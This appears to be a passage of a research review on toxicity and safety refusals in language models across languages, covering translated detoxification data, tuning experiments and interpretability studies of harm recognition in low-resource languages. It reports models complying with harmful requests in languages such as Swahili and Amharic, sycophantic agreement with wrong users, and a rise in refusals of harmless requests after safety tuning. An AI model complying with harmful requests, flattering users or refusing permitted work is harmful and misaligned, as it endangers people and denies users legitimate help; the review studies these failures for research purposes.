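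The same training had a different effect on an untuned model, lowering the Apertus base model's PolyTox result from 45.9 to 7.1. This doesn't show that multilingual refusals were responsible, because the developers' own instruction-tuned version scored even lower, at 4.7.

Refusals also improved almost as much in languages that were missing from the training data, so a developer may not need to cover every language. However, some models also began refusing more harmless requests. Olmo 3's refusal rate on these rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

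The direction of the gap depends on the model, and some current models have almost no gap. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the original English requests and 0.4% of the translated ones. Olmo 3.1 32B did worse in translation (13.7%) than in English (0%), while Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). These results cover only harmful requests.

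### Translated examples of toxic and harmless text

Pozzobon and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity itself, using labelled comments instead of refusals. They tested two methods on mGPT. The first, DExperts, trains one additional model on harmless comments and another on toxic ones. The second, Goodtriever, keeps the comments in two searchable stores and looks up similar passages as the model writes. Both methods change the score $z$ that mGPT gives to each possible next token:

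$$z'=z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)$$

Here $z^+$ is the token's score based on harmless comments and $z^-$ is its score based on toxic ones. The researchers set $\alpha$, which controls the strength of the correction, to 2.

In a constructed example, mGPT scores an insult at 2.0 and a polite word at 1.5. If these were the only options, it would choose the insult 62% of the time. Suppose the harmless comments give the insult a score of 0.5 and the polite word 1.0, while the toxic comments give the insult 1.5 and the polite word 0.5. The insult's new score is $2.0+2(0.5-1.5)=0$, and the polite word's is $1.5+2(1.0-0.5)=2.5$. The chance of choosing the insult falls to about 8%.

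In six high-resource languages, including English, comments originally written in each language reduced expected maximum toxicity by 38% with Goodtriever and 28% with DExperts, while comments translated from English reduced it by 44% and 32%. The larger reduction from translated comments is surprising because translation often makes toxic text milder. Pozzobon and colleagues suspect that the toxicity scorer explains it, since much of the scorer's training text was also translated from English. Native speakers judging the outputs might find no advantage to using translated comments.

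The choice of comments mattered more than whether they were translated. The researchers first translated the same 13,000 English comments into every language, and DExperts reduced toxicity by 36% in the high-resource languages but only 12% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. When the researchers instead translated a different set of comments into each language, the reductions were 38% and 43%. The three languages were no longer at a disadvantage, even though all their comments were still translations.

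A likely reason is that DExperts learns from all the languages together, so using different comments in each language gives it several times as many distinct examples. Goodtriever, which can't combine what it learns from different languages, worked better with the same comments in every language. The result comes from one small model and needs repeating, but it suggests that developers should translate a wide variety of examples before paying for native data.

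### Tuning on harmless sentences made a chatbot more toxic

Beniwal and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons between English data and the same amount of data in another language. They also tested the tuned models on harmless prompts, which is closer to ordinary use than the toxic prompts in most of this research. These are the average toxicity scores of Aya Expanse 8B on 100 harmless prompts in each language, before and after tuning on 300 harmless sentences:

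| Language of the prompts | Before tuning | Tuned on English | Tuned on the same language | Tuned on Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| German | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Hindi | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Tuning on sentences in the user's own language worked better than tuning on English ones in four of the five languages. But the model ended up less toxic than before only in Spanish, and tuning on Hindi made it about five times as toxic in Hindi. In Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian, Spanish sentences worked better than sentences in the language itself, which a simple shortage of data in those languages can't explain.

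The harmless sentences were polite rewrites of abusive ones, so they may still have drawn the model towards hostile subjects. Training on a few hundred standalone sentences may also have weakened what Aya Expanse had learned from instruction tuning. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which tuning a model on harmless data in a new language weakened its safety.

Beniwal and colleagues also trained models on 10%, 20% and 30% of the sentences, or 30 to 90 per language. These small amounts reduced Aya-23 8B's toxicity on toxic prompts in Arabic, English and Spanish, but increased Aya Expanse's toxicity on harmless prompts in every language. The condition labelled 100% combines all the languages, so the series doesn't show how much data any one language needs. The language labels may also be wrong, because the tables list Amharic as a test language where the text names Chinese.

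### Avoiding insults and refusing requests are different skills

A model can avoid an insult just by making certain words less likely, often without fully understanding the user. Refusing a harmful request requires more, because the model has to work out what the user wants, recognise the harm and give a different kind of answer.

This helps explain why English data worked so well against toxicity and so poorly in the experiments on refusal. Tuning Llama 2 7B with DPO on English pairs of toxic and harmless text cut its average toxicity by 57% across 17 languages. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on English safety data, its harmful rate fell from 86% to 43% in English. The average across Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French fell only from 75% to 71%, although all four languages have plenty of text.

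Part of this contrast could come from the training method, since supervised fine-tuning on English text also failed to reduce toxicity in other languages. Shen and colleagues' English-only reinforcement learning, which did use preferences, brought the average in the same four languages down only to 70%, but it was also weak in English, at 60%. A fairer comparison would apply DPO to two copies of the same model, one trained on toxic and harmless continuations and the other on harmful answers and refusals.

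Collecting more Hindi refusals is therefore unlikely to do much to reduce unprompted insults in Hindi. There is better evidence for using a varied set of toxic and harmless examples, even translated ones. We can't say whether either approach would work in Igbo or Kamba, because Perspective API doesn't cover them and none of these studies measured toxicity in those languages.

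## Does a weaker command of the language make a model more toxic?

A weaker command of the language may make a model more toxic, but the evidence is indirect and some of it suggests the opposite. Translation systems add more insults in languages with little training text, often when their output stops following the source sentence. But a chatbot with a very weak command of a language may produce text too short or garbled to insult anyone. Four studies from 2026 examined models' internals to see whether they distinguish harmful from harmless requests in such languages, and their results partly conflict.

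### How weak language skills could cause toxicity

When a model's training data includes little text in a language, most words appear in only a few contexts, so the model may learn what a word means without learning when it is offensive. The Czech phrase "ty vole", literally "you ox", is friendly between close friends but rude to a stranger. A model trained on few examples of the phrase could use it in a reply to a customer.

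A model with a weak command of the language may also drift off topic. If it captures only part of the prompt's meaning, the words it has already written have more influence on what comes next. It may then start producing a common kind of web text, such as spam or a quarrel in a comment thread.

A model that is weak in a language may also fail to detect that its own text is abusive. English safety tuning reduced the activity of neurons linked to toxic text in mGPT, but a Hindi insult might barely activate such neurons in a model that is weak in Hindi.

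### Translation systems insert insults when they lose the source

This kind of toxicity is easy to spot in translation, because any insult that isn't in the original sentence must be the system's mistake. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) describes a test with 472,000 English sentences about demographic groups, translated into 164 languages. Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained added toxicity. The languages with the most added toxicity tended to be low-resource.

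*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a multilingual translation system, distinguishes two ways a system can add toxicity to a translation. It may mistranslate a harmless word as a toxic one, or it may hallucinate a toxic word that corresponds to nothing in the source. To tell these apart, the researchers estimated how much each output word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation written so far. When the system wrongly produced "idiots" in a translation from Wolof, only 35% of the influence came from the source, which suggests hallucination. For "ass" in a translation from Quechua, the figure was 20%. In another example, 68% of the influence on the word "penis" came from the source, which suggests a mistranslation.

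These two errors closely match the first two steps of the argument, misjudging a word and drifting off topic. In the larger test, the influence of the source text correlated significantly with toxicity in 84% of the languages, and the researchers recommend reducing hallucination. Automatic toxicity counts can flag harmless words in small languages, but people also checked translations in eight directions and confirmed that added toxicity was common.

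This is the best evidence that weak language skills can cause unrequested toxicity, but it may not apply to chatbots. Languages with little text also tend to have noisier training data, and *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* recommends cleaning that data to avoid mistranslations. Some of the added toxicity may therefore come from bad sentence pairs rather than a lack of text. Chatbots also go through preference tuning, which could suppress insults that a translation system would produce.

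### How weak language skills could reduce toxicity

A model has to know a language fairly well to insult someone in it. A model that has learned little may also fail to learn the rare toxic text in its training data, which could be why the smallest Pythia models were the least toxic in English. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier experiments, reports similar rates of toxic output across model sizes. Size is also only a rough guide to a model's skill in any one language.

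A model that drifts off topic doesn't necessarily become abusive either. It tends to produce the kind of text that was most common in its training data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that one model, AfriqueQwen, inserted Bible verses into its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana. Much of the web text in small languages is religious, so a model that drifts off topic in one of them is more likely to produce religious text than insults.

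*Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, shows how hard it is to test either argument. The developers gave several models 50 French prompts, many of them toxic, and measured expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations. GPT-2 scored 0.63, GPT-3 scored 0.68 and GPT-J, an open English model, scored 0.73. The developers read GPT-2's output and found that it couldn't write sensible French, so they concluded that its low score was not comparable with the others.

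Cedille, which its developers made by training GPT-J further on French, was less toxic than GPT-J. They took this as a sign that improving the model's French had also made it safer. But the extra training changed both the French text the model had learned from and how well it wrote French, so the comparison can't show which change reduced toxicity.

### Broken text can look safe or unsafe

Most of Llama 2's answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant or broken text. Such text usually passes a toxicity test, but it may fail a test of refusals because the model didn't decline.

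Native speakers who read model outputs for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found a lot of broken text, which is evidence of weak language skills. Qwen2.5 switched from Twi into French, Wolof or Yoruba, and from Amharic into Chinese or Japanese. Its Amharic output also contained corrupted characters. Llama often repeated itself in the low-resource languages. But some unsafe answers were fluent, so they aren't evidence of weak language skills. In one, Mistral complied with a harmful request in grammatical Swahili.

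In the hypothetical example below, a developer tests a model early in its Hindi training and again later. Each time, the model writes 1,000 continuations of harmless prompts.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Broken continuations | 600 | 50 |
| Usable continuations | 400 | 950 |
| Toxic continuations, all of them usable | 12 | 19 |
| Toxic share of all continuations | 1.2% | 1.9% |
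| Toxic share of usable continuations | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Improving the model's Hindi raises the toxic share of all its continuations but lowers the toxic share of its usable ones. The first figure shows how often a user would see an insult, while the second is a better guide to whether the model has learned to be polite.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not having models write anything. The researchers studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They argue that reviewers can't reliably tell a model that agrees with a harmful view from one that is just failing to write the language. They therefore gave six models two prepared answers to each prompt, one agreeing and one not, and recorded which answer each model gave a higher probability per token. Across 38 languages, all six favored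 the agreeing answer more often in languages nearly absent from instruction tuning, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate was 45% in the nearly absent languages, compared with 26% in the high-resource ones.

This method keeps bad grammar from affecting the results, but not weak comprehension. A model that understands nothing and chooses at random will pick the agreeing answer half the time. The average rates in the least covered languages ranged from 35% to 57%, so much of the increase could come from guessing. The increase was also about the same for neutral topics as for dangerous ones, as guessing would produce. But Shah and colleagues report that several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in some of these languages, which random choice alone can't explain.

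### Models often separate harmful requests that they still answer

The four studies of internal representations try to avoid the problem of broken text by examining what a model computes before it answers. All four use deliberately harmful requests, so applying their results to unprompted toxicity is an inference.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, first looked for the part of a model where translations of the same question have similar representations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and six Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how well the representations group by meaning and how well they group by language, using the silhouette score:

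$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is a question's average distance from the other members of its group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a Swahili question averages a distance of 2 from its translations and 8 from the nearest different question, its score for meaning is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. A score near 0 means the question is about as close to a different question as to its translations.

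The early and late layers grouped questions mainly by language, while the middle layers grouped them by meaning. The layer where meaning dominated most strongly was 44% to 68% of the way through the model, depending on the model. The researchers trained a small classifier at that layer to recognise harmful requests in English, Chinese and Korean, and used its output to guide the model's answers. After ordinary safety training in those three languages, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 44–57% of the Swahili requests, depending on the training method. With the classifier, the rate fell to 13%. The model therefore already contained much of the information needed to refuse in Swahili, but ordinary training didn't make it use that information.

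Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which covered three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 79% in mid-resource languages and 44% in the six low-resource languages, which included Amharic, Burmese and Yoruba.

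To test whether the models still distinguished the harmful requests they answered from harmless ones, the researchers averaged each model's representations of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The result is a direction for harmfulness, and a prompt's harmfulness score is how far its representation extends along it. Removing this direction from the model's activations cut refusals in the high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the models rely on it when refusing.

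In most languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC above 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Several languages had a high AUC but few refusals. Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, often too low to trigger a refusal.

Suppose harmful prompts score about 8 in English and harmless ones about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the scores in Amharic are 4 and 1, the model still ranks the prompts correctly but refuses none of them. A lower threshold would fix this. The researchers used a few examples in the target language to reset the threshold, then strengthened the harmfulness signal in prompts above it. The refusal rate for harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 44% to 67%.

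Resetting the threshold left some failures, and the main kind differed between the two models. In Gemma, 94% were harmful prompts that the researchers' classifier had marked as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had caught but the model still answered.

### Harder questions expose weaker recognition

The harmless prompts in that study are everyday instructions, while the harmful ones are mostly blatant demands, so a classifier could separate many of them by topic or style without representing harm.

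Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They trained classifiers on each model's representations of English prompts and applied them to translations into nine languages. The easy test used blatantly harmful requests and everyday instructions. The hard test used XSTest, which contains harmless questions and similarly worded harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a person. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the easy test but only 0.53 on the hard one.

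| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
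| Hindi | Middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

Recognition looks nearly perfect in almost every language on the easy test. On the hard test, it remains strong in the high and middle tiers but drops sharply in the low one. Qwen's result in Amharic is not reliably better than guessing, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60.

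Poor translation can't explain why Qwen's AUC fell so much in Telugu, at least as measured by translating the prompts back into English. The researchers had used a fairly small model to translate the prompts, so they translated the hard ones back and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, yet Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. The Amharic result is less certain because its translations were the worst of all.

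The number of tokens per word may also matter. To translate one English word, Qwen's tokeniser uses about 8 tokens in Telugu and about 1 in Mandarin, so the model must build Telugu words from many fragments. But Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen and lost far less accuracy. When Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and tokens per word, the effect of resource tier was no longer statistically significant. Their nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

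### Why the studies disagree

The difficulty of the test explains most of the disagreement between Aziz and colleagues and Balani and Panda. Both found that Qwen2.5-7B separates blatantly harmful requests from everyday ones in Swahili and Amharic. Only Balani and Panda removed the easy clues, and the separation then weakened. A model can fail to act on an obvious danger that it represents well, and also fail to represent a subtler one. Resetting a threshold can help with the first problem but not the second, because the model hasn't made the distinction that the threshold would rely on.

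The choice of layer may account for part of the drop. Balani and Panda used the layer that worked best in English, which was layer 23 of 28 for the hard test in Qwen. Yang and colleagues found that meaning shared across languages was strongest at layer 19 in the same model, and that later layers increasingly group text by language, so an earlier layer might have worked better in Telugu. But the hard test in Aya Expanse used a middle layer, 20 of 32, and the results were almost as bad.

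*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems to contradict both Aziz and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations and writing versions that fit the local culture. The researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, $r_{\text{en}}$, and the same difference in another language, $r_\ell$. They then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared:

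$$\text{retained share}=\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

With translated prompts, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5) and language. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

A model may still be able to separate harmful from harmless prompts when the retained share is low. In a constructed two-dimensional example, the English difference is (10, 0) and the Swahili difference is (1, 8), so the retained share is (10 × 1) / (10 × 10), or 10%. But if individual Swahili prompts vary little along the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a harmful prompt still scores higher than a harmless one about 96% of the time, so the English direction gives a high AUC. This is much like the shift that Aziz and colleagues describe, in which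 the signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal.

However, this can't reconcile all the results. The retained share was negative in half of the combinations, including Amharic in both Llama and Qwen. A negative share means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average, so ranking prompts by their position along the English direction would usually do worse than chance. Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance in the same languages, but they used different prompts and layers, and their direction came from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences could matter, and someone would have to run both calculations on the same prompts to find out.

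### Does skill in a language predict safety?

Yang and colleagues compared a model's skill in a language directly with its recognition of harm. For Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, they plotted accuracy on the Swahili version of MMLU against the accuracy of their classifier on Swahili requests. The points closely followed the curve

$$A_{\text{safety}}=c\left(1-a\,e^{-b\,A_{\text{MMLU}}}\right)$$

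where $A_{\text{safety}}$ and $A_{\text{MMLU}}$ are the two accuracies and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Recognition improves quickly as a weak model learns more Swahili, then levels off. The fit explained 98.8% of the variation. That sounds impressive, but the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5, and a curve with three adjustable constants will often pass close to six points. Larger models are also better at many things besides Swahili, so the curve doesn't show that Swahili itself made the difference.

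Better language skills don't guarantee safer behaviour. In the MMLU scores that Aziz and colleagues report for Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, Llama averaged 31%, Qwen 27% and Gemma 26%. Yet Gemma refused 73% of the harmful requests, while Llama and Qwen each refused 28%. Llama refused more often in the two languages where it scored highest, so skill may still matter within a single model. But guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so scores this low are a poor way to rank the models' language skills.

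The amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how often a model gives harmful answers either. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 37% of requests in Korean, 13% in English and 9% in Javanese, although Javanese has much less text than Korean.

### What this says about insults

These four studies examined how the model represents a user's request before the model writes anything, but the third step in the competence argument concerns the model's own text. None of the studies tested whether a model that writes an insult in Amharic represents that insult as abusive.

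Recognizing obvious swear words is probably like the easy test, where recognition carries over to most languages. Tone is more like the hard test, because using "ty vole" with a friend but not with a customer requires a model to distinguish two uses of the same words. Models failed to make this kind of distinction in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. If the comparison holds, weak language skills should cause more misplaced rudeness than outright obscenity. Perspective API could easily miss that rudeness because it scores a text without its context.

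### How to test the idea directly

Researchers don't appear to have published an experiment that measures a model's skill in many languages and relates it to toxicity on harmless prompts. *Aya Model* used harmless prompts and found that Aya-101 was less toxic than mT0x in all 14 languages. But it compares models with different tuning and doesn't relate toxicity to either model's skill in each language.

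*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) offers a weak counterexample. The researchers gave GPT-4 ten random prompts that usually got harmless answers in English. In German and Portuguese, some answers had Perspective API toxicity scores around 0.5. GPT-4 presumably knew both languages well, so a weak command of them is an unlikely cause. However, ten prompts is a very small sample, and Perspective API's scores are least reliable in these two languages.

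A better experiment would start with a base model that knows little Hindi and train several copies on increasing amounts of Hindi text. Every batch should contain the same small share of toxic pages, because otherwise, as with Cedille, nobody could tell whether a better command of Hindi or cleaner text had changed the results. Native speakers would test each copy's reading comprehension and ask it to judge whether remarks are friendly or insulting.

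Each copy would then continue harmless prompts written by Hindi speakers, who would mark each continuation as civil, abusive or broken without knowing which copy had written it. Toxic prompts would spoil the test, because models differ greatly in how much a prompt's toxicity affects the toxicity of the continuation. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the two for TinyLlama models, but only 0.04 for GEITje-7B.

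Repeating this with several base models and languages would allow researchers to fit a simple model to the usable continuations:

$$\log\frac{p_{m,\ell}}{1-p_{m,\ell}}=\alpha_m+\beta_\ell+\gamma\,s_{m,\ell}$$

Here $p_{m,\ell}$ is the probability that a usable continuation by a copy of model $m$ in language $\ell$ is toxic, and $s_{m,\ell}$ is that copy's skill in the language. $\alpha_m$ accounts for some models being more toxic in every language, and $\beta_\ell$ accounts for differences between languages in the prompts or the strictness of the speakers. A negative $\gamma$ would mean that toxicity falls as skill rises, which would support the competence argument, while a positive $\gamma$ would support the opposite argument.

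Researchers would need about 3,800 usable continuations from each copy to reliably tell a toxicity rate of 2% from one of 3%, and more if many of them came from the same prompts. They should also report how often each copy wrote broken text. If the share of broken text fell with training while $\gamma$ stayed close to zero, better Hindi would have made the model more useful without making its usable answers more or less toxic.
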